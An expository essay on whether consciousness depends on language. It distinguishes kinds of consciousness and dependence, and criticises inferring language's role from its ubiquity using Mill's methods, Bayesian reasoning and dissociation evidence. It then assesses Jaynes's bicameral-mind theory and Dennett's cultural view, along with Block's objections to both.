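# Does consciousness depend on language? The evidence, and the mistake of taking a faculty involved in everything for its source

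## What it would mean for consciousness to depend on language

Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether a creature needs language to be conscious. Some hold that a creature without words has at most a dim inner life, which would mean that animals and young infants feel little or nothing. Others hold that experience came before language and doesn't need it. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who catalogues theories of consciousness, reports an "overwhelming contemporary consensus" for the second view in Closer To Truth's *Language Relationships*, though he grants that language clearly affects what human consciousness is like.

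Two well-known statements seem to show the disagreement most clearly. The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues in *Consciousness Doesn’t Depend on Language* (2019) that people share the basic experience of life with all mammals. According to Closer To Truth's *Searle’s Language and Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle held that language is crucial for consciousness because it shapes so much of it.

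The conflict between Koch and Searle mostly disappears when their views are read in full. Koch adds that language contributes massively to how people experience the world, above all to their sense of being the centre of a story with a past and a present. Searle credited his dogs with an incredibly rich consciousness, full of smells he could not smell himself, but thought they could not worry about income tax. Searle (2002), in *Consciousness and Language*, defends the common-sense view that animals have beliefs and desires as well as pains and pleasures, though with a narrower range of contents because they lack language. He holds that consciousness came first, language grew out of it, and each then enriched the other, which requires that consciousness can exist without language. Koch's denial that language brings experience into being is therefore compatible with Searle's claim that language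 gives human experience much of its form.

### Four meanings of "consciousness"

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept", a single word for several different things. He compares it to the "degree of heat" that experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence tried to measure. They found source A hotter than source B when they tested how well each melted paraffin, but B hotter when they tested how much ice each melted. More careful measurement would not have settled which source was hotter, because the experimenters did not distinguish heat from temperature.

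An example adapted from one of Block's shows the difference between four meanings of "consciousness". A woman is deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill digs up the street outside. In one sense, she hears it all morning. This is *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience itself, such as what it is like to hear a drill, taste coffee or have a toothache. Koch uses the word this way in an interview for The Psychologist, *Tracking the footprints of consciousness* (2019), where he defines consciousness by what it is like to be in a state and treats reflection on one's own consciousness as a separate category that infants lack. Block concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples.

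At noon the woman suddenly realises that there is a drill outside, and she can now shut the window or complain. The noise has become *access-conscious*, which means its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action, including speech. (Block's own wording is stricter, since he requires the content to be actually broadcast to those systems, not merely within their reach.) She may also realise that she has been hearing the drill for some time. She is then thinking about her own hearing as well as the street, which is *higher-order monitoring*, awareness of one's own mental states. That evening she reflects that she has always become absorbed in conversation, and decides to hold next week's meeting somewhere quieter. Here she thinks of herself as a self with thoughts, a past and a future, which is *reflective self-consciousness*. Block's own notion of self-consciousness requires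 only a concept of oneself and the ability to use it. He suggests that a chimpanzee may show this when it sees a painted spot in the mirror and wipes its own forehead.

Access consciousness does not require language, although its definition mentions speech. Block gives reportability the least weight of the elements in that definition, though he thinks it is often the best practical guide. Pain guides an animal's actions, and the appropriate action depends on where the pain is. A dog that keeps its weight off a sore paw is using that information without reporting it.

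Not everyone accepts that the four can be separated so neatly. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious only when its owner has a thought about being in it. If he is right, and if nobody can have such thoughts without language, then a creature without language feels nothing. Both premises can be disputed. Block asks his readers to imagine two dogs, one with a perceptual state and the other with a similar state and a representation of it. He grants that the second dog is plausibly conscious of something, but it does not follow that the first feels nothing, and he sees no reason to say so. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), accepts a version of the first premise but rejects the second. He holds that experience depends on the faculty for thinking about minds, which he takes to be independent of language.

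### Language, speech and the language of thought

Language here means a learned public system of words and grammar that people can speak, sign or write. A deaf signer who has never spoken therefore has a full language. Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish language from speech. Koch, for example, introduces the evidence from brain damage by asking what happens when people lose the ability to speak, though the cases that matter are those in which people also lose the ability to understand language.

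*Inner speech* is the experience of silently talking to oneself in a public language. Because it is already an experience, pointing to it shows only that words occur in consciousness, which nobody denies.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that we think in a *language of thought*, an inner code with a sentence-like structure, also called mentalese. In this code, the thought that John is tall combines a symbol for John with a symbol for tallness, and the symbol for tallness also appears in the thought that Mary is tall. These symbols are not English words. A Finnish speaker would use the same kind of code, and so would a baby who knows no words.

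If Fodor is right, and if no state is conscious without mentalese, then consciousness depends on mentalese. It would depend on English only if mentalese were English, or if people had to learn a public language before they could have mentalese. Fodor thought instead that a child needs mentalese to learn English. Apes, which have no public language, give some support to the idea that structured thought comes first. They keep track of who is friends with whom, who has groomed whom and who has fallen out. Carruthers argues that to do this, an ape must be able to keep thinking of the same individual while changing its beliefs about that individual's relations, which seems to require thoughts built from recombinable parts. In *Animal Minds*, Hans-Johann Glock avoids confusion by using "language" only for public languages, not for inner symbolisms.

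Carruthers suggests that people use sentences of their natural language to combine information from separate mental faculties, such as the shape of a room and the colour of its walls. These sentences need not have any imagined sound. When they have none, he takes the thought to be unconscious, so on his view people can use language in thought without being aware of it.

### Ways of depending

"Depends on" is as ambiguous as "conscious". Language might be the *historical origin* of some kind of consciousness, in that it helped produce it in our species, even if each person doesn't need language for it today. The psychologist Julian Jaynes proposed an origin of this kind, although by "consciousness" he meant something close to reflection.

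*Developmental dependence* means that an individual needs language to acquire a capacity, though perhaps not to keep it. Carruthers gives the concepts of an electron and of DNA as examples. Nobody would acquire them without language, but that doesn't mean words are involved every time a physicist thinks about electrons. Someone could argue that experience itself depends on language in this way, and Koch considers this objection. He notes that a thorough test would require raising a child in severe deprivation. Instead he cites feral children, who grew up with almost no human contact and little language but who, he says, still experienced the world. Because these children also lacked care and company, they are poor evidence of what language in particular contributes. But the objection predicts that they felt nothing at all, and the extra deprivation could hardly have given them experiences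 they would otherwise have lacked. The harder problem is that Koch has to infer what they felt from how they behaved.

*Necessity in the adult* means that an adult who loses language also loses the capacity. Evidence from brain damage bears directly on this claim but does not refute the developmental one.

Language would be *sufficient* for consciousness if wherever there was language, there was also consciousness. Aubinet, Gosseries and Majerus, in *The interaction between language and consciousness* (2025), review experiments that count against the simplest version of this claim. Chien and colleagues asked people to sort words by whether they had to do with cold or warmth. Before each word they presented another one, which they kept invisible by showing a competing image to the other eye. An unseen "glacier" still sped up the response to "chill", so the brain had processed a word the person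 did not consciously see. Metaphorical links, such as the one between "freeze" and "heartless", had no such effect. Aubinet and colleagues conclude that combining words into larger meanings probably does need consciousness. Even if that held without exception, it would show only that understanding sentences is a sign of consciousness, not that it is the source.

A *constituent* is part of the thing itself. Someone asked what shape the capital letter A encloses will probably picture the letter and see a triangle. Carruthers uses this case to show that an image can be part of thinking, not just an accompaniment to it, and he thinks imagined numerals may play the same part in long division. Whether sentences are also constituents of other conscious thinking is an open question.

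The weakest relation is *modulating*, which means changing the form of something that would exist anyway. *Producing* means bringing it into existence. A man with a toothache learns from his dentist that he has an abscess, and the pain becomes more frightening and perhaps easier to locate. The diagnosis modulated the pain but didn't produce it, since the tooth hurt before he heard the word "abscess".

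Where the line between the two falls depends on how an experience is described. In *Dr. John Searle*, an interview with Children of the Code, Searle joked that some of his friends, unlike his dog Gilbert, suffered from the angst of post-industrial man under late capitalism, which nobody can have without stringing a lot of words together. Language may well produce that particular feeling, but it does so in someone who could already feel uneasy, so the example doesn't support the idea that language produces feeling in general. Anyone who says that language produces consciousness has to specify which experiences, or which kind of consciousness, they mean.

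### What would refute each claim

Pairing each kind of consciousness with each kind of dependence gives many possible theses. Eight of them cover most of the range.

| Claim | Consciousness and dependence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No language, no pain | Phenomenal; necessary at every age | One creature without language that feels pain |
| Nobody comes to feel anything without first learning a language | Phenomenal; developmental | Experience in an infant before language, or in an adult who never learned one |
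| Whoever processes words is conscious of them | Phenomenal; sufficient | A word that affects behaviour while the person experiences nothing of it |
| An adult without language cannot reason from what they see | Access; necessary in the adult | An adult who has lost language and solves new problems from what they see |
| An adult without language cannot notice their own mental states | Monitoring; necessary in the adult | An adult without language who reliably signals when they are unsure |
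| Conscious reasoning consists of sentences | Access; constituent | The same conscious reasoning with no sentence taking part |
| Language first made humans into reflective selves | Reflective; historical origin | Reflective selfhood in ancestors who had no language |
| Language enriches the story one tells about oneself | Reflective; modulating | A sense of one's past and future that stays the same as language grows or fades |

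The psychologist Euan Macphail held something close to the first claim. According to Koch, he thought both language and a sense of self were necessary for consciousness, and concluded that neither animals nor young children experience anything. Koch rejects that claim and accepts the last one, which is hard to deny because people mostly tell their stories in words. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore's speculation that people learn to be conscious, as Kuhn recounts it, resembles the second claim, but Blakemore also allowed a newborn "a kind of brute awareness of the world", so he thought language helps to build the representation of a self rather than awareness itself.

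Aubinet and colleagues warn that necessity and sufficiency are too crude for describing consciousness, because it has many dimensions and several factors may each contribute to it. That is fair for the claims about monitoring and reflection, where language may help a great deal without being necessary. But a single counterexample would still refute the first claim.

Donald Davidson and some other philosophers have argued for another kind of claim, that thought requires language because of what the concepts mean. Observation cannot test this directly. Carruthers replies that such arguments assume a thought can exist only if an interpreter could identify it from what the thinker says, and he sees no reason to accept this assumption.

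### From thought to consciousness

Davidson's argument and much of the experimental evidence are about thought, and showing that thought can occur without language doesn't show that consciousness can. Suppose a brain scan shows that the language network, the set of brain areas that respond to words and sentences, is inactive while someone does arithmetic. The person did the arithmetic without those areas, but some of it may not have been conscious, because much thinking happens outside awareness. Carruthers finds it implausible that all thinking is conscious, and he credits even laboratory rats with states that work like beliefs.

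Searle bridged this gap with the premise that having beliefs requires consciousness. He argued that animals have beliefs, since they correct them in light of what they perceive, and so must be conscious. He concluded that consciousness does not require a symbolic language. The argument depends on that premise, and anyone who accepts that a creature could have beliefs without consciousness will reject it.

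Glock uses the name "lingualism" for the view that animals have no beliefs, desires or intentions because such states require language. This view does not imply that consciousness requires language. If lingualism were true, a dog that could not believe the postman was at the door could still feel pain when someone trod on its paw.

The argument requires evidence that the person or animal was conscious of the content in question. Flexible, unprompted use of that content is good evidence of access, but inferring experience from access requires the assumption that the two normally occur together in creatures with brains like ours. Block thinks they could occur separately in principle but grants that they very often occur together. Testimony is more direct evidence of experience. Someone who loses language for a while and then recovers it can describe what the wordless interval was like, as far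 as memory can be trusted. A dog cannot do this, so researchers have to rely on its behaviour and nervous system.

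## Why a faculty involved in everything can look like the source of everything

A man cooking supper thinks "onions first", hears a familiar voice on the radio and tries to remember the actor's name, then tastes the soup and decides it is too salty. Words are involved in all of this, and they make a difference. Without the word "salty", he might have taken longer to work out what was wrong with the soup. He could easily conclude from this that without words he would have tasted nothing.

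That last move is the *inference from ubiquity*. It has three steps:

1. Language is present in every conscious episode that anyone has examined.
2. Language affects each of those episodes.
3. Therefore language produces them.

The third step fails even if the first two are true, because a faculty that only modulates experience would also be present and make a difference every time. Block remarks in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* that culture changes people's feet, but culture isn't the source of feet. The first step needs checking too, because whether it holds depends on how researchers collect the episodes.

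### Looking for words by asking for words

In his 1983 lecture *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, Jaynes told his audience to imagine asking a flashlight in a dark room to turn itself on and look around for light. It would find light wherever it pointed and conclude that the room was brightly lit. He meant that people who look into their own minds to see how much of their mental life is conscious can find only the conscious part, so they take it for the whole.

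His favourite evidence that most mental activity is unconscious is a 1901 experiment by Karl Marbe, a graduate student at Würzburg. Marbe asked his professors to judge which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. The professors, who had long practice at observing their own minds, were conscious of the problem and of the weights but found nothing conscious in the judgement itself.

The flashlight comparison applies to language when researchers study experiences by asking people to describe them. Suppose that a hundred people each have an experience, and that words play a part in 40 of these experiences. Those 40 people can all describe what happened. Of the other 60, whose experiences contained no words, 40 can't think of much to say, and the researcher drops them from the study. Words played a part in two thirds of the 60 experiences that remain. Now suppose that ten of the 20 remaining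 people whose experiences were wordless mistake the words they found while answering for words they had in mind at the time. The researcher will report that language was present in 50 cases out of 60, or 83%, when the true figure for the original hundred was 40%. The study also excluded infants, animals and people with severe *aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage.

The comparison with Jaynes's flashlight is imperfect. The flashlight lights every corner it is pointed at, but a person can report that an experience contained no words, much as Marbe's professors reported finding nothing conscious in their judging. People can also report without using words, by drawing, pointing or pressing a button. The bias comes from the method, so a better method can reduce it.

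### Whisky and soda

The third step would be unreliable even with a fair sample. Futility Closet's *Club Science* (2013) reprints a story that the physicist Edward Appleton told at the Nobel banquet in 1947. A man who wanted to know why people get drunk gave his friends whisky and soda one evening, then brandy and soda, rum and soda, and gin and soda on the following evenings. They got drunk every time, and he concluded that the soda water must be the cause, since it was the one ingredient common to all four drinks.

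The man was using the *method of agreement*, as the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called it. An investigator collects cases in which an effect occurs and takes the one circumstance they all share to be the cause. The method works only if the cases share nothing else that could be the cause. All four drinks also contained alcohol, which the man overlooked because the alcoholic ingredient had a different name each night.

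Mill's *method of difference* compares two cases that are alike except that one factor is present in only one of them. If the effect disappears along with the factor, the factor is the cause or an indispensable part of it. If the man had served soda water alone, his friends would have stayed sober, which would show that soda is not sufficient for drunkenness. If he had served the whisky neat, they would still have got drunk, which would show that soda is not necessary either.

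The more soda he added to a measure of whisky, the weaker the drink was, and the longer his friends probably took to get drunk on it. This makes the story a closer match for the argument about language, because soda was present and had some effect every evening but made nobody drunk.

The conscious episodes of ordinary adults have much in common besides language. They all involve a waking brain, for example, and nearly all involve some memory of the last few seconds. Someone who is conscious without language would be the equivalent of neat whisky, and language at work without consciousness would be the equivalent of plain soda. A small example of the latter is the unseen word "glacier" that sped up people's response to "chill".

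More evenings of drinking whisky and soda would not have shown which ingredient caused the drunkenness. In *A System of Logic*, Mill complains that unscientific inquirers rely too much on the number of their cases. Once they are sure of the facts, more cases of the same kind add nothing. A single case without a factor that all the others share is more useful than any number of cases with it. On this reasoning, ten thousand more descriptions from adults who have language would do little to support the theory that language produces consciousness.

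Mill thought that agreement across enough varied cases could put beyond reasonable doubt that a factor is either the cause of the effect or another effect of the same cause. The second possibility is serious for language. Whatever made human brains capable of grammar might also have made them capable of more elaborate kinds of experience, and the two would then occur together even though neither produced the other.

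### How much is ubiquity worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way of measuring how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't bear on the hypothesis, since it was equally likely either way.

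Suppose someone picks an episode at random from a collection of 1,000 conscious episodes and 1,000 unconscious ones, so the odds that it is conscious are even. Then they learn that a certain factor was present in it.

| | Present in conscious episodes | Present in unconscious episodes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the episode is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor A | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 | about 51% (950 of 1,850) |
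| Factor B | 60% | 6% | 10 | about 91% (600 of 660) |

Factor A is present in nearly every conscious episode, but it is almost useless as a sign of consciousness because it is also present in nearly every unconscious one. Factor B is much less common but a far better sign. Anyone who infers a mental process from activity in a brain area, a practice called reverse inference, likewise has to compare how often the area is active when the process is occurring with how often it is active when the process is not.

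A good sign of consciousness isn't necessarily its source. Consciousness in this collection can't require factor B, which is missing from 400 of the conscious episodes, or factor A, which is missing from 50. If those 50 episodes are genuine, the other 950 don't change the conclusion about factor A.

The same rule applies to the theory itself. If consciousness requires language, every conscious episode contains language, and the probability that a study finds it in all of them is 1. If consciousness doesn't require language, a researcher who studies only adult speakers, and asks them to describe what they experienced, will very probably still find language in every episode. If that probability is 95%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, and the study raises an undecided person's confidence in the theory from 50% to 51%.

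If language is involved in all conscious experience, that is some evidence that it is the source of consciousness, because a true source would be involved in all of it. The theory that sight is the source fails this test, because blind people are conscious. But plenty of things pass it that nobody takes for the source of experience, such as the supply of blood to the brain. Finding language everywhere would be much stronger evidence if researchers had looked in places where they would not otherwise expect it.

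### What a dissociation adds

A *dissociation* is a case in which one capacity is missing while another remains. It is usually the closest that research on people gets to removing a common factor and seeing whether the effect remains. If consciousness requires language, any report of a conscious person without language must be wrong about either the language or the consciousness. Suppose a researcher who looks for such a case has a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting one if the theory is true, and a 50% chance of reporting one if it is false. The likelihood ratio is one tenth, so one report lowers an undecided reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to about 9%. Language's involvement in everything had raised the same reader's confidence by only one percentage point.

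These numbers are invented too, and the result depends on the 5% chance of error. A careless study might have a much higher chance of error, and its report would then be much weaker evidence.

A *double dissociation* adds a case of the opposite kind, here language without consciousness. Researchers want both because a single case can mislead them. If a patient can no longer name colours but can still match them, matching may just be easier and survive more damage. A second patient who can name colours but not match them would rule that out. But a case of consciousness without language is enough to refute the claim that consciousness requires language. Language without consciousness bears on a different claim, that language is sufficient for consciousness.

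Evidence from dissociations is also limited, because a patient who fails every test of speech and comprehension may still have some language that the tests missed, perhaps a few familiar words or a little inner speech. Repeating the tests in writing, with gestures and on different days makes this less likely, but researchers can rarely rule it out.

The patient may also have found another way of doing things. Mill points out that a cause may produce an effect that could also have come about without it. A woman who used to plan her day in words might, in the months after a stroke, learn to plan it in pictures. Her success would show that planning is possible without language, but not that language had played no part in her planning before the stroke, or that other people plan in pictures. Testing her in the first few days would leave less time for such compensation, although she would probably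 be much more ill.

A dissociation in an adult also doesn't show whether consciousness needed language to develop. A stone arch that stands on its own may still have needed a wooden frame while builders were putting it up. To test for developmental dependence, researchers have to study infants, animals, or people who grew up without a language.

### Causes, parts and after-effects

Even if someone found a factor that they couldn't separate from consciousness at all, it might not be its source. Two discussions from outside the debate about language help explain why.

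The philosopher Andy Clark holds that the mind can extend beyond the head. In his view, a notebook can be part of a person's memory if it is reliably available and typically used, the person trusts it more or less automatically, and the information in it is easy to get at. Adams and Aizawa reply, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

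They call the mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*: concluding that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. For example, the nerve endings at a muscle release a chemical that makes the muscle contract. The release of the chemical causes the contraction but is not part of it.

Inner speech meets Clark's conditions better than any notebook does, because it is always available and people seldom question it. This connects language very closely to conscious thought. But if Adams and Aizawa are right, a close connection doesn't make language a part of conscious thought, let alone the source of experience.

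Adams and Aizawa also distinguish what a thing is made of from what had to happen before it could exist. Someone who pictures two overlapping circles to represent the members two sets share relies on a convention that other people invented, and without it there would have been no such image. Adams and Aizawa regard this as a fact about the image's history, like the fact that nobody could have pictured a car before there were cars. It doesn't make the convention part of the image. The same may be true of Carruthers's example, the concept of an electron.

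Their objection removes a bad argument but doesn't settle what the parts of thinking are. They say that settling this requires a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no well-established one. Anyone who wants to say whether language is part of consciousness is in a similar position. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* replies to the objection by arguing that constitution can unfold over time, so that a continuing exchange between two things may be part of what makes up a process. If so, the line between causing a process and being part of it is less sharp than the example of the nerve and the muscle suggests. But someone who holds that language is part of consciousness would still have to show that its exchanges with experience are of this kind, and showing that they are constant wouldn't be enough.

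The second discussion comes from neuroscience, where researchers looking for the basis of consciousness in the brain often show people the same faint picture many times. People see it on some trials but not on others, and the researchers compare brain activity between the two. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) argue in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* that this comparison mixes together the *prerequisites* of the experience, the brain activity that directly corresponds to it (its *substrate*), and its *consequences*.

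One example of a prerequisite is the phase of the brain's ongoing ten-per-second rhythm. Experimenters used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people see a flash, and the chance of seeing one was 15% higher when the pulse arrived at one phase of the rhythm than at the opposite phase. The rhythm was already at that phase before the pulse, when there was no flash to experience, so the phase can't have been the experience.

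The example of a consequence comes from the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that is important for memory. Certain neurons there fire when a person reports recognising a picture and stay silent when the person does not. The match is so close that a researcher could tell from the firing alone which pictures the person had recognised. By the standard of the table above, these neurons are a far better sign of consciousness than factor B. Yet people with damage to this region, and even people who have lost it entirely, still have experiences from moment to moment, though they can't form memories of them. Aru and colleagues conclude that the neurons are involved in storing the experience, not in having it. Without the evidence from brain damage, researchers could easily have mistaken these neurons for the source of consciousness.

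In these comparisons, people usually do better at the task when they consciously see the picture, so some of the difference in brain activity may reflect how well they performed. Lau and Passingham designed a test in which people did equally well whether or not they consciously saw the picture. They found a difference in only one part of the prefrontal cortex, not in the extensive network that earlier studies had reported. They applied the method of difference more carefully, by holding constant a second factor that varied with consciousness.

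Aru and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect research on inner speech. Hearing the word "heron" may lead someone to look at the right part of the riverbank, which would make the word a prerequisite of seeing the bird. Or the person may see the bird first and then think "heron", which would make the word a consequence. The word and the experience occur within a second or so of each other either way, so if a study recorded only whether they occurred together, both cases would appear to support the theory that language produces experience.

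### Five questions to ask of every case

The evidence on language and consciousness comes from sources as different as stroke patients, infants and brain scans, but the same five questions apply to all of it.

1. Was language really absent? Someone who can't speak may still understand, sign, read or talk silently to themselves. A deaf child without a signed or spoken language may have invented gestures that do some of the same work.
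2. Since when? Only people who never had a language can test developmental dependence, and a person who lost language ten years ago has had time to find other ways of thinking.
3. Which kind of consciousness does the case concern? A patient's success at a puzzle is good evidence of access but not of reflective self-consciousness.
4. How did the researchers measure it? If they relied on spoken reports, people without language were bound to seem less conscious than they were. If they relied on behaviour, they had to assume that experience goes with it.
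5. What else was missing? General anaesthesia takes away language and experience together, but it also takes away memory and voluntary movement, so the fact that they disappear together says very little about which of them depends on which.

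## Jaynes and Dennett on consciousness as a product of language and culture

Jaynes used his flashlight comparison to prepare for his own theory. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he argued that consciousness developed out of language only about 3,000 years ago, and that whole civilisations had farmed, fought wars and built cities without being conscious. The book found many readers but few academic supporters. Forster (2016), in *Thomas Forster Tries to Understand Julian Jaynes*, recalls the philosopher Peter Lipton saying that everyone agrees there are two good ideas in the book, but no two people agree on what they are.

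### What Jaynes took away from consciousness

Jaynes began by listing things that consciousness is not. He argued that people can learn without it, and suggested an experiment in which someone holds a coin in each hand, tosses them across each other and tries to catch each one in the opposite hand. This takes 15 to 20 attempts to learn. The person may be conscious of looking silly while picking coins up off the floor, but not of the learning itself. Jaynes also argued that consciousness does not record experience like a camera. People who remember their last swim often see themselves in the water from above, a view they never had.

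He also denied that perception requires consciousness. If it did, he said, white blood cells would be conscious, because they sense bacteria and devour them. This argument works only against someone who thinks all sensing is conscious. Someone can think that seeing a red apple is an experience and still deny that blood cells have experiences.

Jaynes concluded that there could once have been people who spoke, understood, perceived and solved problems but were not conscious. His examples show only that people often do these things without reflecting on them. Someone practising with the coins still sees them and feels them land, so she is phenomenally conscious the whole time.

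Jaynes's defenders blame many of the objections to his theory on the word "consciousness". According to the Julian Jaynes Society's *Consciousness Is the Word Preventing People from Understanding Jaynesian Psychology* (2022), readers supply their own definitions of the word. The Society's *Hypothesis One* restates his claim as one about "introspective consciousness".

### How "I see the solution" could create a mental space

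Jaynes's account of consciousness starts with metaphor. When someone says that snow blankets the ground, the thing being described is how thickly and completely the snow covers it. Jaynes called this the *metaphrand*. The *metaphier* is the familiar thing it is compared to, a blanket on a bed. The blanket's associations, such as warmth and sleep, are *paraphiers*. These carry over to the snow, so that the earth seems to be asleep until spring. The sleeping earth is a *paraphrand*, a new feature that the metaphrand acquires from the comparison.

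Jaynes applied the same analysis to the mind. Suppose that long ago a man worked out how to do something, had no word for what had happened, and said he could "see" the solution. The metaphrand was solving the problem, which Jaynes thought needed no consciousness. The metaphier was seeing with the eyes. People see things in a space, so space is one of the paraphiers of seeing. It carried over to problem-solving, and after enough repetition people seemed to have a space inside them where they could look at problems and memories. Jaynes called this paraphrand *mind-space* and considered it the primary feature of consciousness.

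In Jaynes's account, seeing in mind-space also requires someone who sees, so people acquired an *analog "I"* by analogy with the body that looks around a room. It has no content of its own, and Jaynes distinguished it from the self, which people learn to think about later. A woman deciding whether to take a job in another town might send her analog "I" ahead to walk from the station to the office. She will probably also imagine her first week there and how she will look back on this decision. Jaynes called this habit of fitting events into a story *narratization*. In doing it, she treats time as a kind of space, with last summer behind her and next spring ahead.

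The difficulty is explaining why anyone would have chosen the word "see" for thinking. Perhaps people could already picture objects and routes, and used visual words because they fitted. In that case the mental space came before the vocabulary. Jaynes's main evidence is how many of our words for the mind are spatial or visual, such as "broad-minded" or "at the back of my mind", but there would be just as many whichever came first.

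### The bicameral mind

Jaynes reasoned that if consciousness came from language, we should be able to find out when it began by reading what ancient people wrote. In what he took to be the oldest parts of the *Iliad*, when a hero faces an important choice, a god tells him what to do and he obeys without deliberating. Jaynes took this almost literally. He proposed that people in early civilisations heard voices, much as some people with schizophrenia do now, and that the voices came from their own brains. One part of the mind made the decisions and the other carried them out, and neither was conscious. He called this kind of mind *bicameral*, after legislatures with two chambers. He suggested that the voices were produced in the right hemisphere of the brain and perceived by the left, but said that the rest of the theory did not depend on this idea.

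In Jaynes's account, people got through an ordinary day by habit, but the stress of a new problem brought on a hallucinated voice. Because people could hallucinate the orders of an absent chief or king, a ruler could control a town too large to supervise in person. Jaynes says that in Mesopotamia the head of state was a wooden statue with jewels for eyes, and people came to it with questions and received directions.

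In Jaynes's account, such societies were fragile. Overpopulation and mass migration disrupted them, and writing weakened the voices because people could turn away from a tablet, unlike a voice in the head. Jaynes dated the change to consciousness to somewhere between 1400 and 600 BC. Mesopotamian artists of the period showed kings begging before empty thrones, and a poet complained, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared". People who no longer heard the gods tried to learn their wishes from astrology or the entrails of animals. In the Hebrew Bible, Jaynes contrasted the prophet Amos, who relays the words of the Lord, with the author of Ecclesiastes about 600 years later, who "saw in my heart" that wisdom was better than folly. But the two books also differ in genre, since a prophet's job was to pass on messages and a sage's was to reflect.

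Elsewhere the evidence fits the theory badly. In the first book of the *Iliad*, Achilles is already weighing whether to kill Agamemnon or control his anger when the goddess Athena arrives, and she asks him to hold back if he will listen. Later Odysseus, left alone as the Trojans close in, argues with himself about whether to run. Jaynes admitted many exceptions and attributed them to later additions. Some parts of the poem probably are later than others. But if deliberation is the reason for calling a passage late, the poem can't be evidence that early Greeks did not deliberate. Mesopotamian evidence also fits the theory badly. On a tablet of the Gilgamesh story from some centuries before 1400 BC, the hero tells a tavern-keeper that he wept over his dead friend and dreads his own death.

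Classicists had been arguing about Homeric minds for decades. Bruno Snell, whose view was closest to Jaynes's, thought that Homer's Greeks had no sense of self. E. R. Dodds thought that they knew people did things but attributed the reasons to gods and demons. Jaynes used Agamemnon's excuse for taking Achilles's captive mistress as an example, but it fits Dodds's reading better. Agamemnon says that Zeus and fate were the cause, not he, but then offers to pay compensation, as if he also regarded the act as his own.

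Block came to a similar conclusion in his 1977 review of the book for the *Boston Globe*. He pointed out that the ancient texts are full of deceit. Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles to frighten the Trojans, and Joseph's brothers dip his coat in goat's blood to fool their father. Even if a hallucinated voice told Odysseus to build the wooden horse, Odysseus still planned the trick, because the voice was his own. Block considered it far more likely that the ancients thought much as we do but had a different theory of how they thought. He conceded that such a theory might have made them less introspective.

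In 2021, Boban Dedović compared the mental vocabulary of 34 versions of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, and the results supported some of Jaynes's claims. But we can't decide between the two explanations by counting words, because a poet who uses more words for the mind may have a new kind of mind or just a new way of describing the old one.

### Dennett's software

The philosopher Daniel Dennett kept the idea that culture made human consciousness but was willing to give up much of Jaynes's history. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), as Block quotes it in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Dennett holds that human consciousness is too recent to be part of the brain's innate machinery and is largely a product of cultural evolution. He calls it a huge complex of *memes*, units of culture that people copy from one another, such as the wheel or the alphabet. He compares the brain to hardware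 and the memes a child picks up to software.

A thought experiment that Dennett (1994) describes in *Get Real* as central to his view suggests how words could do this. An early human who is stuck on a problem calls out for help, but nobody else is there. Hearing her own question prompts her to answer it, just as somebody else's question would have. The answer was already in her brain, but it could not reach the part that needed it. Talking to herself creates a new route through the air, which becomes internal if she later learns to do it silently.

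Dennett had already defended Jaynes in 1986, in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*. He wrote that the theory seemed preposterous on the face of it, but he took it very seriously as a "just-so story", a speculative account of how something might have come about. He thought its parts were replaceable. He most wanted to discard the hallucinations, and was also content to drop the claims about the brain's hemispheres. He wanted to keep the idea of a revolution in how people's brains processed information, some time after language began. He saw this as a change in software, which leaves few fossils, so Jaynes had to study its "printouts", such as texts and figurines.

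This defence makes the voices and the dates optional, so the ancient texts can no longer refute Dennett's version of the theory. Jaynes considered a weaker version of his own theory, in which consciousness began soon after language and existed alongside the voices for a time, but he rejected it because it was almost unfalsifiable.

### Block's objection

In a 1981 review, Block accused Jaynes of confusing consciousness with the concept of consciousness. Even if Jaynes were right about all the historical events, he would have shown only that the concept arrived around 1400 BC. Consciousness itself could have existed earlier, just as gravity existed before Newton had a concept of it.

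Block later developed a fuller objection to Dennett in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* He goes through the meanings of "consciousness" and asks whether culture could have created consciousness in each sense.

- **Phenomenal consciousness.** Block thinks the claim is plainly false. Children acquire their culture by seeing and hearing, so they can't get sight and hearing from it. Nor does he think anyone should seriously ask whether Helen Keller first experienced eating when she began learning language at seven.
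- **Access consciousness.** This is false too, because even dogs have it. Finding out that access was not a basic biological feature of people would be as amazing as finding out that cats came from space.
- **Monitoring.** A child who says "Carry me, my leg hurts" is thinking about her own pain. Block can't believe that some clever child had to discover how to do this.
- **Self-consciousness of a minimal kind.** This is an empirical question, but the chimpanzees that pass the painted-spot test count against the cultural theory.
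- **Self-consciousness of a sophisticated kind.** Here the claim is true but banal. Nobody can think of himself as the chairman of a department without the concept of a chairman, which is certainly a product of culture.

Block agrees that culture affects experience, but he writes that "we must not conflate cultural influence with cultural creation." In an example he borrows from Dennett, someone discovers a lost Bach cantata whose first seven notes happen to be those of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", and modern listeners cannot hear it as Bach's audience in Leipzig would have. Culture also affects feet. People who have walked barefoot in the Himalayas all their lives have different feet from people who wear narrow high heels for eight hours a day, but culture did not create either group's feet.

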